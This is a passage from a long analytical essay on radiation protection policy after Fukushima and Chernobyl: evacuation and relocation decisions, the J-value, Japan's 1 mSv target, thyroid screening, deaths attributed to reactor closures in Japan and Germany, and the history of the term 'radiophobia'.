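*A message to Fukushima* (Sutou 2016), by a Japanese pharmacologist who believes low doses are beneficial, blames the government's limit of 1 mSv a year for stirring up fear and so causing more than 1,600 deaths. The dates don't fit, because the government adopted 1 mSv as its long-term target in August 2011, after the sharpest rise in nursing home deaths, which came in the first 90 days. The figure was already the normal limit for the public, so it could have added to people's fear before August, but no evacuation order used it.

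The first evacuation order covered a circle around reactors that were overheating and exploding. Later that month Shunsuke Kondo, the head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission, gave the prime minister a worst-case scenario in which people might have to leave areas up to 170 km away. Even someone who believed that radiation was harmless below a threshold of 100 mSv could not have known from this that doses would stay below it.

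The order also prevented some substantial doses. UNSCEAR estimated in 2013 that evacuation had spared adults in the 20 km zone up to about 50 mSv, and infants up to about 750 mGy to the thyroid, which is comparable to what many children received at Chernobyl. By the official slope, the order prevented at most about 195 eventual cancer deaths, and that assumes all of the roughly 78,000 people in the zone avoided 50 mSv. Leaving was a sensible precaution for a family with a baby, but moving a bedridden patient was sensible only with an ambulance, a nurse and a bed at the destination.

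Fear of radiation made things worse in Minamisoma. Lorry drivers refused to enter the city, and its mayor appealed for help on YouTube because food and fuel were running out. Nomura and colleagues list both fear and shortages as reasons the homes left. But the drivers, like the managers, were afraid of an unknown dose.

The next order depended more on how officials judged small doses. On 22 April the government gave people outside the circle a month to leave areas where they might receive 20 mSv in a year. As Murakami and colleagues explain, 20 mSv is the bottom of the ICRP's range for emergencies, which runs up to 100 mSv. The figure comes from limits for workers, which the ICRP based mainly on a Royal Society judgement that an annual risk of death of 1 in 1,000 was about the most anyone should accept. If the government had been sure that doses below 100 mSv did no harm, it could have chosen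 the top of the range and let many of these people stay at home.

### Relocation and the J-value

Officials deciding whether to keep people away for years have time to measure doses and compare costs, unlike in an emergency evacuation. Philip Thomas, a professor of risk management at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues developed the J-value ("J" for judgement) for such comparisons. The J-value is the cost of a safety measure divided by the most it would be reasonable to spend on it.

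Thomas and Waddington (2019), in *Fallacies in criticisms of the J-value*, describe how the method finds that maximum. It starts from an index of life quality that rises with both income and life expectancy. In its simplest form this is

$$Q = G^{1-\varepsilon}X$$

where $G$ is a person's yearly income, $X$ is their remaining life expectancy and $\varepsilon$ reflects how quickly extra money loses its value to them. A safety measure reduces $G$, because somebody has to pay for it, and increases $X$. For small changes, life quality stays the same when the yearly cost is

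$$\Delta G = \frac{G}{1-\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{\Delta X}{X}$$

Anything more expensive has a J-value above 1, which means that by this measure it leaves people worse off and the money would be better spent on something else.

*J-value assessment of relocation measures following the nuclear power plant accidents* (Waddington, Thomas and colleagues, 2017) applied the J-value to Chernobyl and Fukushima. Soviet authorities moved about 115,000 people in 1986, and another 220,000 had to move after 1990. The J-value justified moving between 26% and 62% of the first group and nobody in the second. According to the University of Bristol, it justified relocation when staying would shorten a person's life by about nine months, and people in the second group would have lost three months at most. It did not justify any of the long-term relocation at Fukushima.

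The Fukushima study counts 160,000 people as relocated. But *Measurement of Individual Doses of Radiation by Personal Dosimeter Is Important* reports that only 109,000 of about 154,000 evacuees came from areas under evacuation orders. The other 45,000 left without being told to, so a better government rule might not have kept them at home.

Jones-Lee and Chilton (2017) object in *Valuing safety* that life expectancy is too narrow a measure of what people want from safety. In their example, quoted by Thomas and Waddington, a 40-year-old can halve either this year's risk of death, about 14 in 10,000, or the risk in the year after turning 80, about 660 in 10,000. Halving the later risk adds about six times as much life expectancy, yet someone might reasonably care more about surviving this year. Thomas and Waddington reply that the later reduction is 40 times larger and would cost much more,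 so the J-value would still favour the earlier one. This doesn't really answer the objection, which is about whether a day of life is worth the same whenever the danger comes. This matters here because radiation mostly kills late in life, whereas a bad evacuation kills within weeks.

The two sides are direct rivals, since Jones-Lee and Chilton helped develop the survey-based valuation that Thomas wants to replace. Thomas and Waddington also say that three independent methods in a wider research project all led to the conclusion that governments should relocate people sparingly, if at all. I find that persuasive for the second Chernobyl relocation, where the gains in life expectancy were small on any method. For Fukushima, the answer depends more on what the calculation leaves out. Including deaths caused by moving would strengthen the case against relocation, while including residents' fear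 of living on contaminated land would weaken it.

The no-safe-dose message also contributed more to the second Chernobyl relocation than to the first. *Assessment of the Risk of Medium-Term Internal Contamination in Minamisoma City* notes that the standard for recommended relocation was set at 5 mSv a year, five years after the accident. Under Ukraine's 1991 law, people could claim help to move at 1 mSv. But politicians wrote these rules after the authorities had concealed the extent of the contamination for three years, and voters had little reason to accept a laxer standard from the same officials.

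### The 1 mSv target and food limits

Japan's target of 1 mSv a year is a better test of the message than the evacuation, because the government chose it after the emergency and with measurements in hand. The target was never a condition for going home. The government lifted evacuation orders once the expected dose was below 20 mSv a year, basic services were working and officials had consulted residents. Yet many people took 1 mSv as the line between safe and dangerous, and towns used it to decide where to clean up. Officials converted it into a reading on a Geiger counter with the same assumptions about time outdoors as in the dispute over school playgrounds:

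$$(0.23 - 0.04) \times (8 + 0.4 \times 16) \times 365 \approx 1{,}000 \text{ microsieverts} = 1 \text{ mSv a year}$$

Any place reading 0.23 microsieverts an hour or more, including 0.04 of natural background, qualified for clean-up. Actual doses were often lower than such conversions suggest. In Nihonmatsu, which the government never evacuated, Fujimura and colleagues report that children's average dose fell from 1.5 mSv a year in 2011 to 0.65 in 2014.

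Workers scraped up about 14 million cubic metres of soil and waste, and the clean-up cost about 4 trillion yen (roughly $35 billion). A generous estimate is that it spared each of the prefecture's two million people 10 mSv over their lifetime. That totals two million person-rem, worth about $10 billion at the NRC's benchmark of $5,200 per person-rem. On health grounds alone, the clean-up cost several times what American regulators would pay for the same reduction in dose, even though their benchmark is based on assuming that the linear model is true.

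*How to incorporate the dose-rate effect into evaluation of cancer risk* (Tatsumi and Tanooka, 2014) describes a symposium at which the policy researcher Keishiro Ito argued that applying a level as strict as 1 mSv had caused unnecessary distress and economic damage. At the same meeting, Michiaki Kai, a specialist in radiation risk, defended the linear model as the best basis for estimating cancer risk. Both can be right, because the model estimates the risk at 1 mSv but doesn't determine whether a society should spend trillions of yen to avoid it. In 2016 Japan's environment minister, Tamayo Marukawa, said the 1 mSv target had no scientific basis, and then had to apologise and withdraw the remark.

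Residents had a strong argument for the target that did not depend on fear. They had not agreed to any contamination, and before the accident a nuclear plant could not lawfully have exposed them to more than 1 mSv. They could expect their land to be cleaned whatever the risk of cancer, just as they could if a neighbour had spilled oil in their garden.

It is harder to show that the target kept people away from home and so harmed their health. The first evacuation order ended in April 2014, after years of clean-up, and some local leaders wanted lower doses before residents returned. In November 2013 Japan's nuclear regulator tried to shift attention to the doses that individuals actually received. *External exposure assessment in the Fukushima accident area for governmental policy planning* reports that the government decided in August 2021 to clean up remaining areas and lift their orders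 during the 2020s. But evacuees who don't plan to return also cite a lack of hospitals and shops, or the lives they have built elsewhere.

Some people who returned also faced doses that were not trivial. Sutou gives estimates of 0.6 to 2.3 mSv a year for Tamura, 1.1 to 5.5 for Kawauchi and 3.8 to 17 for Iitate. On the linear model, one year at 17 mSv adds about a 1 in 1,200 risk of fatal cancer. Sutou calls the danger negligible in all three places, but that conclusion relies on a threshold that nobody has established.

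Food limits can do similar damage with less benefit. In May 1986 Sweden limited radioactive caesium in reindeer meat to 300 becquerels per kilogram. An adult who ate a kilogram at that limit would receive about 0.004 mSv, roughly a ninth of the dose from a coast-to-coast US flight. Mc Laughlin describes severe effects on the livelihood, culture and mental health of the Sámi, the indigenous people who herd reindeer in northern Scandinavia. Sweden raised the limit to 1,500 becquerels in June 1987, and Norway raised its limit to 6,000 that year. In 2002 Lars-Erik Holm, the head of Sweden's radiation authority, said publicly that the original limit had been "far too low". Herders who ate reindeer every day did need some protection, but advice to those families could have protected them without stopping sales to people who ate the meat twice a year.

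### Thyroid screening

In October 2011 Fukushima Prefecture began offering ultrasound scans of the thyroid, a gland in the neck, to about 368,000 people who had been 18 or younger at the time of the accident. It did so because children had developed thyroid cancer after Chernobyl, and because officials lacked good dose records. In March 2011 they had directly measured radiation in the thyroids of only 1,080 children.

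Sutou cites early results of 110 confirmed or suspected cancers among 298,577 people examined, or about 370 per million. Japanese doctors had normally diagnosed about three cases per million young people a year, so the screening found at once as many cases per million as they would normally have diagnosed in more than a century. By 2025, repeated rounds had brought the total to more than 300.

In 2015 the epidemiologist Toshihide Tsuda and colleagues attributed much of the excess to radiation, arguing that screening could not explain an increase of about thirtyfold. Most specialists, including UNSCEAR, concluded that screening could explain it. Many people have small thyroid cancers that grow slowly or not at all. Sensitive scans find some of these years early and others that would never have caused symptoms. Diagnosing the second kind is called overdiagnosis. In South Korea, mass screening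 of adults raised the number of thyroid cancer diagnoses about fifteenfold between 1993 and 2011, while deaths from the disease hardly changed.

The pattern in Fukushima also differs from Chernobyl's. The cancers appeared in the first round of scans, sooner than radiation was likely to cause them, and mostly in people who had been teenagers in 2011. At Chernobyl, the youngest children were the most vulnerable, and the increase began about four years after the accident. Thyroid doses were far lower in Fukushima than at Chernobyl.

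Unnecessary treatment can do lasting harm. Most of the young people with a diagnosis have had surgery, which can damage the voice, and some will take hormones for life. Others live with a cancer diagnosis that they might never have received without screening. In 2018 an expert group at the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) recommended against screening whole populations for thyroid cancer after a nuclear accident. It suggested offering long-term monitoring only to people who had received a thyroid dose of at least 100 to 500 mGy when young. The group did not assess Fukushima's programme, but few if any children there are thought to have received a dose that high.

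Surgeons who treated the patients deny that they operated on harmless tumours. The programme doesn't usually investigate nodules of 5 mm or less, and Shinichi Suzuki, who led much of the surgery, reported that the cancer had spread to nearby lymph nodes in most of the patients. This shows that the tumours were not all tiny and dormant. It doesn't prove that early surgery helped, because young people with thyroid cancer usually survive even after it has spread.

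Some families want the scans to continue because they don't trust official dose estimates and fear that ending the programme would hide evidence. In January 2022 six young people with thyroid cancer sued TEPCO, arguing that radiation had caused it. To them, "overdiagnosis" can sound like a way of dismissing a serious illness. Critics of the programme reply that holding scans during the school day made it hard for children to refuse, and that many families did not know the scans could do harm. A voluntary programme outside school, with a clear explanation of overdiagnosis, would address much of that criticism and still offer scans to those who want them.

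The no-safe-dose message probably influenced the screening less than Chernobyl did. Parents had seen a real epidemic of thyroid cancer after that accident and wanted to know whether another had begun. Even someone firmly convinced that radiation is harmless below some threshold might have scanned the children, because so few of their doses had been measured.

### Counting the harm of protection

Radiation protection's principle of justification already rules out measures that do more harm than good. Mc Laughlin argues that authorities apply it too narrowly, because the ICRP's definition of harm covers cancer, inherited disease and years of life lost to radiation, but not depression, lost livelihoods or deaths on evacuation buses. Mc Laughlin wants emergency guidance to count all of these and to include separate plans for frail old people.

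The case for separate plans is the stronger part of the proposal. Nomura and colleagues report that before 2011, 54 of Fukushima's 59 municipalities said they had strategies for evacuating elderly people in a disaster, yet some care homes evacuated without any help from the prefecture. Japan has since changed its guidelines so that people who would be endangered by a rushed move can shelter in buildings with filtered air, close to the plant if necessary, until suitable transport and a place to receive them are ready. These shelters work only if staff and supplies can reach them, which was the problem in Minamisoma.

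Counting distress is harder, because it can justify more protection as well as less. If fear of contaminated soil makes people ill, removing the soil may improve their health even where the radiation is harmless, and the 1 mSv clean-up then looks more reasonable. But Soviet and Japanese authorities played down serious releases when they feared panic, and an official could cite the stress of evacuation as a reason to do the same. One safeguard would be to publish the expected deaths from radiation and from the protective measure separately for each age group, so that a 20-year-old nurse and a 90-year-old resident could see that their risks differ.

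## Deaths and emissions from closing nuclear plants after Fukushima

Closing a reactor is also meant to protect people, but it can kill them, because they must then get electricity from another source or use less of it. Replacement harm is the death, illness or emissions caused by whatever replaces a technology given up out of fear. Within 14 months of the Fukushima accident, Japan had stopped all its reactors, and Germany permanently closed eight of its seventeen in 2011. Estimates of the resulting deaths range from about a thousand to more than twenty thousand.

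Nobody can count the deaths from these closures directly, so researchers compare what happened with a scenario in which the reactors kept running. Much of the disagreement between their totals comes from different assumptions about that scenario.

### Electricity prices and winter deaths in Japan

Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, studied deaths from cold after the closures made homes more expensive to heat. Japanese power companies replaced the lost nuclear output mostly with imported fuel, often burned in old plants that had stood idle. Fossil fuels' share of generation rose from 62% to 88% in four years. Each region had a single supplier, which needed the government's permission to raise prices, so electricity prices rose at different times and by different amounts. Between January 2011 and December 2014, they rose by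 38% in the Tokyo region and 33% in Hokkaido, but by about 15% in Chugoku, which had used little nuclear power.

The researchers used these differences to compare 21 large cities month by month from 2007 to 2014. They allowed for each city's usual seasonal pattern and for changes that affected the whole country. Their argument has three steps:

| Change | Estimated effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
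| Price rises by 10% | Households use 3.0% less electricity two months later | 1.1 |
| One more hour below 0°C | The monthly death rate rises by 0.028% | 0.012 |
| Price rises by 10% | Each hour below 0°C raises the death rate by a further 0.011% | 0.004 |

The two-month delay makes sense, because households learn the price from their bills. Most Japanese homes use electric air conditioners for heating as well as cooling. The extra deaths in freezing weather came mainly from heart and circulatory disease, which cold is known to worsen.

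From these estimates, Neidell and colleagues calculated that higher prices caused 320 deaths a year, or 1,280 from 2011 to 2014. The 21 cities contain 28% of Japan's population, so the national total would be

$$\frac{1{,}280}{0.28} \approx 4{,}570$$

if the rest of the country responded in the same way and had the same weather. People quote both totals, which can look like a revision between drafts, but the difference is only in how many people they cover. Both already appear in the 2019 working paper, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*. Its conclusion was blunter, that applying the precautionary principle (acting against a possible danger before the evidence is complete) had "caused more harm than good".

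The totals are uncertain. If they are as uncertain as the last step in the table, the 95% range for the 21 cities is about 400 to 2,200 deaths. They also count only hours below freezing. The cities had five times as many hours at 0 to 4°C, and each was about as deadly, yet higher prices appeared to reduce deaths slightly in that range. Although that result was not statistically significant, adding those hours would leave a total that could easily be zero. Sapporo, the largest city in Hokkaido, accounts for more than half of the sample's exposure to freezing weather, and many homes there use kerosene or gas. But the price effect remained when the researchers left Hokkaido out.

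The shutdown caused only part of the rise in electricity prices. Prices also rose by 14% in Okinawa, which had no nuclear power, partly because oil had become expensive.

Neidell and colleagues compare their national total of 4,570 deaths with 1,232 evacuation deaths and a projected 130 deaths from radiation, and conclude that higher electricity prices killed more people than the accident. That conclusion depends on the figures used for the accident. Adding the roughly 2,350 certified disaster-related deaths to the 2,400 cancer deaths implied by the official slope gives a total slightly above 4,570. But electricity prices stayed high after 2014, so deaths from cold may have continued. Expensive electricity probably killed some people, perhaps thousands, but it is uncertain whether it killed more than the accident did.

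### Cutting nuclear power instead of coal

Kharecha and Sato, in *Implications of energy and CO2 emission changes in Japan and Germany* (2019), asked how many people would have lived if the two countries had cut coal power by as much as they cut nuclear power. For each year they calculated

$$\text{avoidable deaths} = (\text{nuclear output in 2010} - \text{nuclear output that year}) \times (d_{\text{coal}} - d_{\text{nuclear}})$$

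where $d$ is the number of deaths per terawatt-hour (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours). They derived rates for coal of 12 in Japan and 14 in Germany from a global study of air pollution. For 2011 to 2017 the formula gives 21,000 avoidable deaths in Japan and 4,600 in Germany. They then added 2,300 deaths from the extra coal and gas that Japan really burned, for a total of about 28,000.

The 2,300 deaths are attributed to the new coal and gas power that replaced nuclear power. The 21,000 are mostly a missed opportunity to prevent deaths, because they come largely from coal plants that were already running in 2010. Kharecha and Sato's figures imply that, to prevent them, Japan would have had to give up about four-fifths of its coal power almost overnight, which no government was proposing. Adding the two Japanese figures also counts some electricity twice, because the roughly 1,750 TWh of nuclear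 output Japan lost over the period could not have replaced both 1,750 TWh of existing coal power and another 789 TWh of new coal and gas power.

The study is still a useful reminder that there were alternatives to closing the reactors. A government that wanted to prevent as many deaths from power generation as possible would have closed its coal plants first.

### What replaced Germany's reactors

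Germany is harder to study because wind and solar power grew quickly just as the reactors closed. The new wind and solar power might have replaced coal if the reactors had stayed open, but a chart of annual output can make it seem that renewables simply replaced nuclear power.

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, trained a machine-learning model to predict each power plant's output from electricity demand, fuel and carbon prices, the weather and the output of renewables. They ran it twice for every hour, once with the closures and once with the reactors still running, which leaves less demand for other plants to meet. The difference shows which plants produced more because of the closures. From this they estimated the extra pollution, the deaths it caused and the cost.

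One weakness is that hourly data for individual plants begin only in 2015, so the model estimates how plants operated in 2011 from data recorded several years later.

The working paper put the cost at $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from deaths due to air pollution. The often-quoted figure of 1,100 deaths a year also comes from this early version. The published article extends the data to 2019 and gives a lower range, which Deschenes (2022) summarises in *Out of phase* as €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths. Coal and net imports replaced most of the lost output. Germany exported more electricity in 2017 than in 2010, so "net imports" here means it would have exported even more with the reactors running.

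Germany's last three reactors closed in April 2023. Estimates since then of the whole phase-out's effects differ about fourfold. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, a preprint that uses hourly generation data, estimates 5,800 avoidable deaths and 230 million tonnes of greenhouse gases. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (Núñez-Mujica, Pineda and colleagues, 2026), a report for the pro-nuclear groups WePlanet and the Anthropocene Institute, estimates more than 24,000 deaths and 950 million tonnes of carbon dioxide by March 2026.

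Both estimates imply about 25 deaths per million tonnes, so they roughly agree on how deadly the replacement fuel was but differ on how much of it they attribute to the nuclear exit. Núñez-Mujica and colleagues assume that the reactors would have kept producing as much electricity each year as in 2010, and that coal replaced 98% of the lost output until 2023. These assumptions become less plausible over time, as the reactors age and renewables replace more of the coal.

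Two other studies compare Germany with a "synthetic" Germany, a weighted average of other countries chosen to resemble it before the closures. Renuart and Li (2025), in *Environmental impact of 2011 Germany's nuclear shutdown*, found that the closures worsened air pollution. Germany's nitrogen oxide emissions fell by about 7% between 2010 and 2015, less than they would have without the closures. *Nuclear phase-out* found that Germany's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels also fell more slowly than the synthetic Germany's at first, but that the gap had disappeared by 2023. If that is right, the harm was temporary, and multiplying a fixed annual toll by fifteen years greatly overstates it.

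Germany's 2023 figures may make the nuclear exit look less harmful than it was, though. According to Clean Energy Wire's *Q&A Germany's nuclear exit one year after*, weak industrial demand was holding down electricity use, and Germany went from exporting a net 21 TWh to importing a net 22 TWh. Any pollution from generating the imported electricity is counted in other countries' figures.

### Objections and replies

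Agora Energiewende, a German think tank that supports the energy transition, argues that Germany's nuclear exit made room for a rapid expansion of wind and solar and built political support for it. If so, Germany would have had fewer wind farms had it kept its reactors, and the comparisons above exaggerate the harm. Deschenes replies that coal and imports still replaced most of the nuclear output after accounting for faster investment in renewables. That covers the years up to 2019, but it can't show what would have happened to German politics without the exit. Agora Energiewende also points out that coal and gas use fell between 2022 and 2024, but both might have fallen further with the reactors running.

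Estimates of pollution deaths, like the disputed estimates of radiation deaths, multiply a tiny added risk by a very large population. Kharecha and Sato's 4,600 German deaths over seven years amount to a risk of about 1 in 125,000 per person per year. Under the linear model, a single radiation dose of about 0.16 mSv carries the same risk. Anyone who calls the radiation risk at that dose imaginary but quotes the pollution deaths as fact needs to explain why they treat the two estimates differently.

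In studies of millions of people, epidemiologists have found higher death rates among those who breathe the pollution levels common in Europe and North America. They have no comparable evidence for radiation doses of a fraction of a millisievert. But nobody can observe the effect of the small amount of pollution that the closures added, so researchers have to assume that the same relationship between pollution and deaths holds for it. Kharecha and Sato say the true toll could be anywhere from half their estimate to 30% above it.

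**Accidents and waste.** Closing a reactor removes the chance that it will melt down. A rough calculation shows how much that is worth. The world's reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years in total and have had two accidents on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima. If the ten German reactors that closed by 2017 were as dangerous as that average, and an accident cost €200 billion (roughly the Japanese government's estimate for Fukushima), the expected cost of running them would be

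$$10 \times \frac{2}{20{,}000} \times €200\text{ billion} = €0.2\text{ billion a year}$$

Even at the bottom of the published range, an accident would have to cost about €3 trillion before the closures paid for themselves. That is about fifteen times what Fukushima cost, a large gap even though an accident in densely populated Germany could cost far more than Fukushima did. Waste costs change the result less, because Germany already has decades of waste to bury and is still looking for a site. Jarvis and colleagues likewise found that even the largest estimates of the benefits were far below their $12 billion estimate of the costs. The margin is narrower with the published figures, and Deschenes concedes that the benefits are hard to measure.

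**Other policies.** Germany was changing its whole energy system and fuel prices were moving too, which seriously confounds any before-and-after comparison. Jarvis and colleagues therefore gave their model the same demand, prices and renewable output in the runs with and without the closures. The synthetic comparisons can't separate the effect of the closures from that of everything else Germany did differently from its neighbours. Kharecha and Sato don't say what caused the changes and examine only their consequences.

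The European Union's emissions trading system also complicates estimates of carbon emissions, because it caps the total and requires German power plants to hold permits. When these plants burn more coal, they use permits that someone else might have used, so lower emissions elsewhere may have offset some of the extra German emissions. The cap doesn't help people who live downwind of a coal plant, because it doesn't cover soot or sulphur.

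### Why the reactors closed

Germany's move away from nuclear power began long before Fukushima. Protesters occupied proposed reactor sites in the 1970s, and the Green party grew partly out of that movement. Fallout from Chernobyl reached much of the country in 1986. That same year, the operators of an experimental reactor at Hamm-Uentrop further damaged trust by trying to conceal a radioactive release. In 2000, a coalition government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the power companies to close every reactor by about 2022.

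Angela Merkel's centre-right government extended the lives of Germany's reactors in late 2010, then reversed the decision within days of the Fukushima accident. About 250,000 people joined protests, and an election was due that month in Baden-Württemberg, which Merkel's party had governed since 1953. The party lost the state to a coalition led by the Greens. The government's 2011 plan largely restored the deadline from before the extension, so not all the deaths since then can be attributed to panic over Fukushima. Without the accident, many of the reactors would have closed later, but a future government might have ended the extension anyway.

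Cost explains little of Germany's decision to close its reactors. New reactors are expensive to build, but Jarvis and colleagues assume that existing German ones cost only about $10 per megawatt-hour to run, less than coal or gas plants. Núñez-Mujica and colleagues also point to the coal industry and its unions, whose allies in the Social Democratic Party had their own reasons to prefer coal.

Fear of small doses played some part in Germany's 2011 decision to close its nuclear plants. In 2007 the German Childhood Cancer Registry reported that children under five who lived within 5 km of a nuclear plant were about twice as likely as other children their age to develop leukaemia. The finding alarmed many parents, although the doses from the plants were far too small to explain it even on the linear model, and the researchers could not identify the cause. But the 2011 decision followed an accident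 that had just driven more than 100,000 people from their homes, and someone who believed that 100 mSv was harmless could still have feared a meltdown near Hamburg.

The no-safe-dose message may have had a more indirect effect. Fukushima looked so catastrophic partly because people had to leave such a large area. If the limit for the later evacuations had been higher than 20 mSv a year, the accident might have looked less frightening in Germany.

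Japan's reactors stopped for routine inspections, and then regulators and local politicians would not let them restart, though the government never decided to abandon nuclear power. Neidell and colleagues trace the shutdown to old fears about radiation. Kharecha and Sato stress tougher safety rules in their paper, but *How Energy Choices After Fukushima Impacted Human Health and the Environment*, their shorter account of the same work, calls public opposition "a major factor" in both countries. After TEPCO's failure to raise its tsunami defences, it was reasonable to ask whether other plants had the same problem, so some of the harm from Japan's shutdown came from a necessary check. The case for blaming fear is stronger for the later years, when plants stood idle long after engineers could have inspected them.

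### Restarts in Japan and the end of nuclear power in Germany

Japan allowed the first reactor to restart under the new rules in August 2015. Fourteen had restarted by the end of 2024, and they supplied just under a tenth of the country's electricity. In February 2025 Japan adopted an energy plan that dropped the aim of relying on nuclear power as little as possible and set a target of about 20% of electricity by 2040. Niigata's governor consented to the restart of the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in November 2025, and in January 2026 TEPCO started a reactor there, the company's first restart since the accident. TEPCO stopped the reactor almost at once because of an alarm and started it again in February.

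Distrust can still stop a reactor from restarting. In January 2026, the power company Chubu Electric admitted that it might have selected data in a way that understated the earthquake risk at its Hamaoka plant, and the regulator suspended its review of the plant.

Germany has no working reactors, and many of its leaders regret that. World Nuclear News' *Tributes paid as Germany's last nuclear plants close* (2023) reported criticism of the last three closures from Friedrich Merz, then leader of the opposition, and from Bavaria's premier Markus Söder, who called the closures a "serious mistake". Merz became chancellor in May 2025, but his coalition agreement with the Social Democrats did not include reopening any plants. The argument has continued. Brussels Signal's *Former German finance minister claims nuclear phase-out has not harmed the country* (2026) contrasts that claim with an estimate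 of 19,200 deaths from the extra coal. The owners are dismantling the reactors, and in October 2025 they blew up the two cooling towers at Gundremmingen, where one reactor had run until the end of 2021.

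## Radiophobia: a diagnosis, a description or a dismissal

Writers who blame fear for closed reactors, evacuation deaths and lost pregnancies often call that fear radiophobia. Some mean an illness, while others mean only that people overestimate the danger of radiation, which a healthy person can do. Officials can also use the word to end an argument, because once they call a villager radiophobic, they no longer have to discuss how much radiation the villager received or who should pay for a doctor.

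### From X-rays to radio sets and back

Doctors complained about the fear of radiation before they had a name for it. In February 1898, a little over two years after the discovery of X-rays, a Denver doctor named Stover told colleagues that an "unfortunate fear of burns" was hampering the city's surgeons. In *A Protest against the Fear of Dermatitis*, he blamed a lurid newspaper story about a young woman who had lost the hair on one side of her head, and local reports that an X-ray operator had badly burned his hands. Later complaints about the press were similar. But early X-ray work was dangerous, and British radiologists who entered the profession before 1921 had a cancer death rate 75% higher than that of other doctors.

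The word "radiophobia" seems to date from 1903, when Albert Soiland gave a paper in Los Angeles called "Radio-phobia and radio-mania". It probably first referred to X-rays, although Lindberg (2021) writes in *J'accuse*, an opinion article in the Journal of Radiological Protection, that it first concerned radios and radio waves. Nobody had a radio set at home in 1903, and Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, describes Soiland as the first doctor in Southern California to specialise solely in radiology. Doctors of the time used "radio-" for X-rays, as in *Is Radio-Therapy a Fad?* (1905), a letter about X-ray treatment. Soiland's title suggests that he was contrasting too much fear of X-rays with too much enthusiasm for them.

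Newspapers used the word "radiophobia" in connection with radio sets from the 1920s to the 1940s. One reported that the film star Joan Crawford suffered from it, meaning that she was afraid of loudspeakers.

The medical sense had returned by November 1951, when an American journal of surgery and obstetrics ran an item called "Radiophobia: a new psychological syndrome". Majia's Blog (2016) lists it as the earliest example its author could find. Science News' *U. S. Suffers Radiophobia* appeared on 26 December 1959, and a newspaper article from the same news service soon blamed the fear on the National Academy of Sciences' 1956 report about genetic hazards. The charge that the no-safe-dose message made people radiophobic is therefore more than sixty years old. The 1951 item counts against the charge if it was about X-rays, as its place in an obstetrics journal suggests, because it appeared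 five years before the Academy's report.

The blog's author, by contrast, argues that the promoters of "radiophobia" were doing "social engineering" to get people used to atomic technology. That may be true of some later users of the term, but it can't be true of Soiland, who was speaking four decades before the bomb.

### Why it is not a clinical phobia

Leonid Ilyin and O. A. Pavlovskij, scientists at an institute of the Soviet health ministry, presented their account of Chernobyl at a conference in Vienna in the autumn of 1987. In *Radiological consequences of the Chernobyl accident in the Soviet Union* (Ilyin and Pavlovskij, 1987), they wrote that chronic stress was causing "radiation phobia syndrome" in part of the population, and that this might threaten health more than the radiation did. They gave no criteria for diagnosing the syndrome, and they reported no increase in psychiatric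 and neurological disease in the same regions.

They had observed adults worrying about their children's health and the disruption of daily life. By their own data, parents had good reason to worry. In the first weeks, milk near the accident contained roughly 10 to 100 times the permitted amount of radioactive iodine, and a few children received thyroid doses of 1.5 Gy or more. The paper also offered unfounded reassurances. It said that the authorities had immediately advised people in Pripyat to limit their time outdoors, but residents heard nothing. It also noted that no exposed child had developed leukaemia in 1986 or 1987, but that was too early to tell, since leukaemia began to appear among the atomic bomb survivors only two to three years after exposure.

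The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual defines a specific phobia as a "marked fear or anxiety about a specific object or situation", as quoted in The Oxford Scientist's *Phobias*. The fear must also be out of proportion to the danger, typically last at least six months, and cause serious distress or interfere with normal life. Most fear of radiation doesn't fit this definition well. Someone with a phobia of dogs panics at the sight of a dog, but nobody can see radiation, so people near Chernobyl were reacting to what they had heard or to officials' refusal to tell them things. A psychiatrist also can't judge whether a fear is out of proportion without knowing the dose. Lindberg, who defends the concept, agrees that "radiophobia" is a misnomer as a clinical term.

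A few people might qualify for a diagnosis. Undark's *Of Science, Fear, and Nuclear Radiation* (2019) describes a mother who had not hugged her son for three weeks after an X-ray of his broken leg, because she thought he might still be radioactive. But phobias usually persist even after people learn the facts, and she seems to have accepted the facts as soon as a hospital's radiation specialist explained them. She had a false belief, which the linear model does not support.

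Many people in the former Soviet Union had real symptoms, including exhaustion, poor memory and muscle pain. Ross Pastel, a US Army scientist who reviewed the Russian literature in 2002, concluded that radiation probably had not caused them directly, because they did not increase with dose and appeared in both heavily and lightly contaminated areas. That is a good argument against radiation damage, but it doesn't show that the symptoms were a phobia. Pastel compared them to chronic fatigue syndrome.

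### The case that fear exceeds the risk

"Radiophobia" can be used without implying a medical condition. Lindberg defines it as a relationship with radiation marked by "a clear mismatch concerning the actual and perceived health effects of radiation exposure". He blames radiation scientists for allowing this mismatch to persist.

The American physicist Rosalyn Yalow, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1977 for a method of measuring tiny amounts of substances in blood, had made the same accusation in a column in Medical Physics. She traced "radiation phobia" to the idea that any amount of radiation is hazardous, and told her colleagues that they encouraged it whenever they added up tiny doses over huge populations. Lindberg dates the column to 1988, but the transcription in *Nobel Prize winner Dr. Rosalyn Yalow, nuclear medicine pioneer and fierce critic*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights,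 gives March/April 1989.

Her main example was John Gofman, an American scientist who predicted 14,710 leukaemia deaths from Chernobyl. Yalow called this obviously exaggerated, because only about 90 extra leukaemia deaths had occurred among 80,000 atomic bomb survivors. The comparison is faulty, since the fallout reached hundreds of millions of people. But a fairer calculation supports her. In *Unwarranted Fear About The Effects Of Radiation Leads To Bad Science Policy*, Yalow gives the survivors' average dose as 27 rem, or 0.27 Sv. Ilyin and Pavlovskij put the average Soviet citizen's eventual dose from the accident at 1.2 mSv. If leukaemia rises in a straight line with dose, the number of deaths among roughly 280 million Soviet citizens would be

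$$\frac{90}{82{,}000 \times 0.27} \times 280{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0012 \approx 1{,}400$$

Fallout in other countries would raise the total, but nowhere near tenfold. So Gofman's figure was far too high even under the linear model, and a scientist could have corrected it in public without claiming that small doses are harmless.

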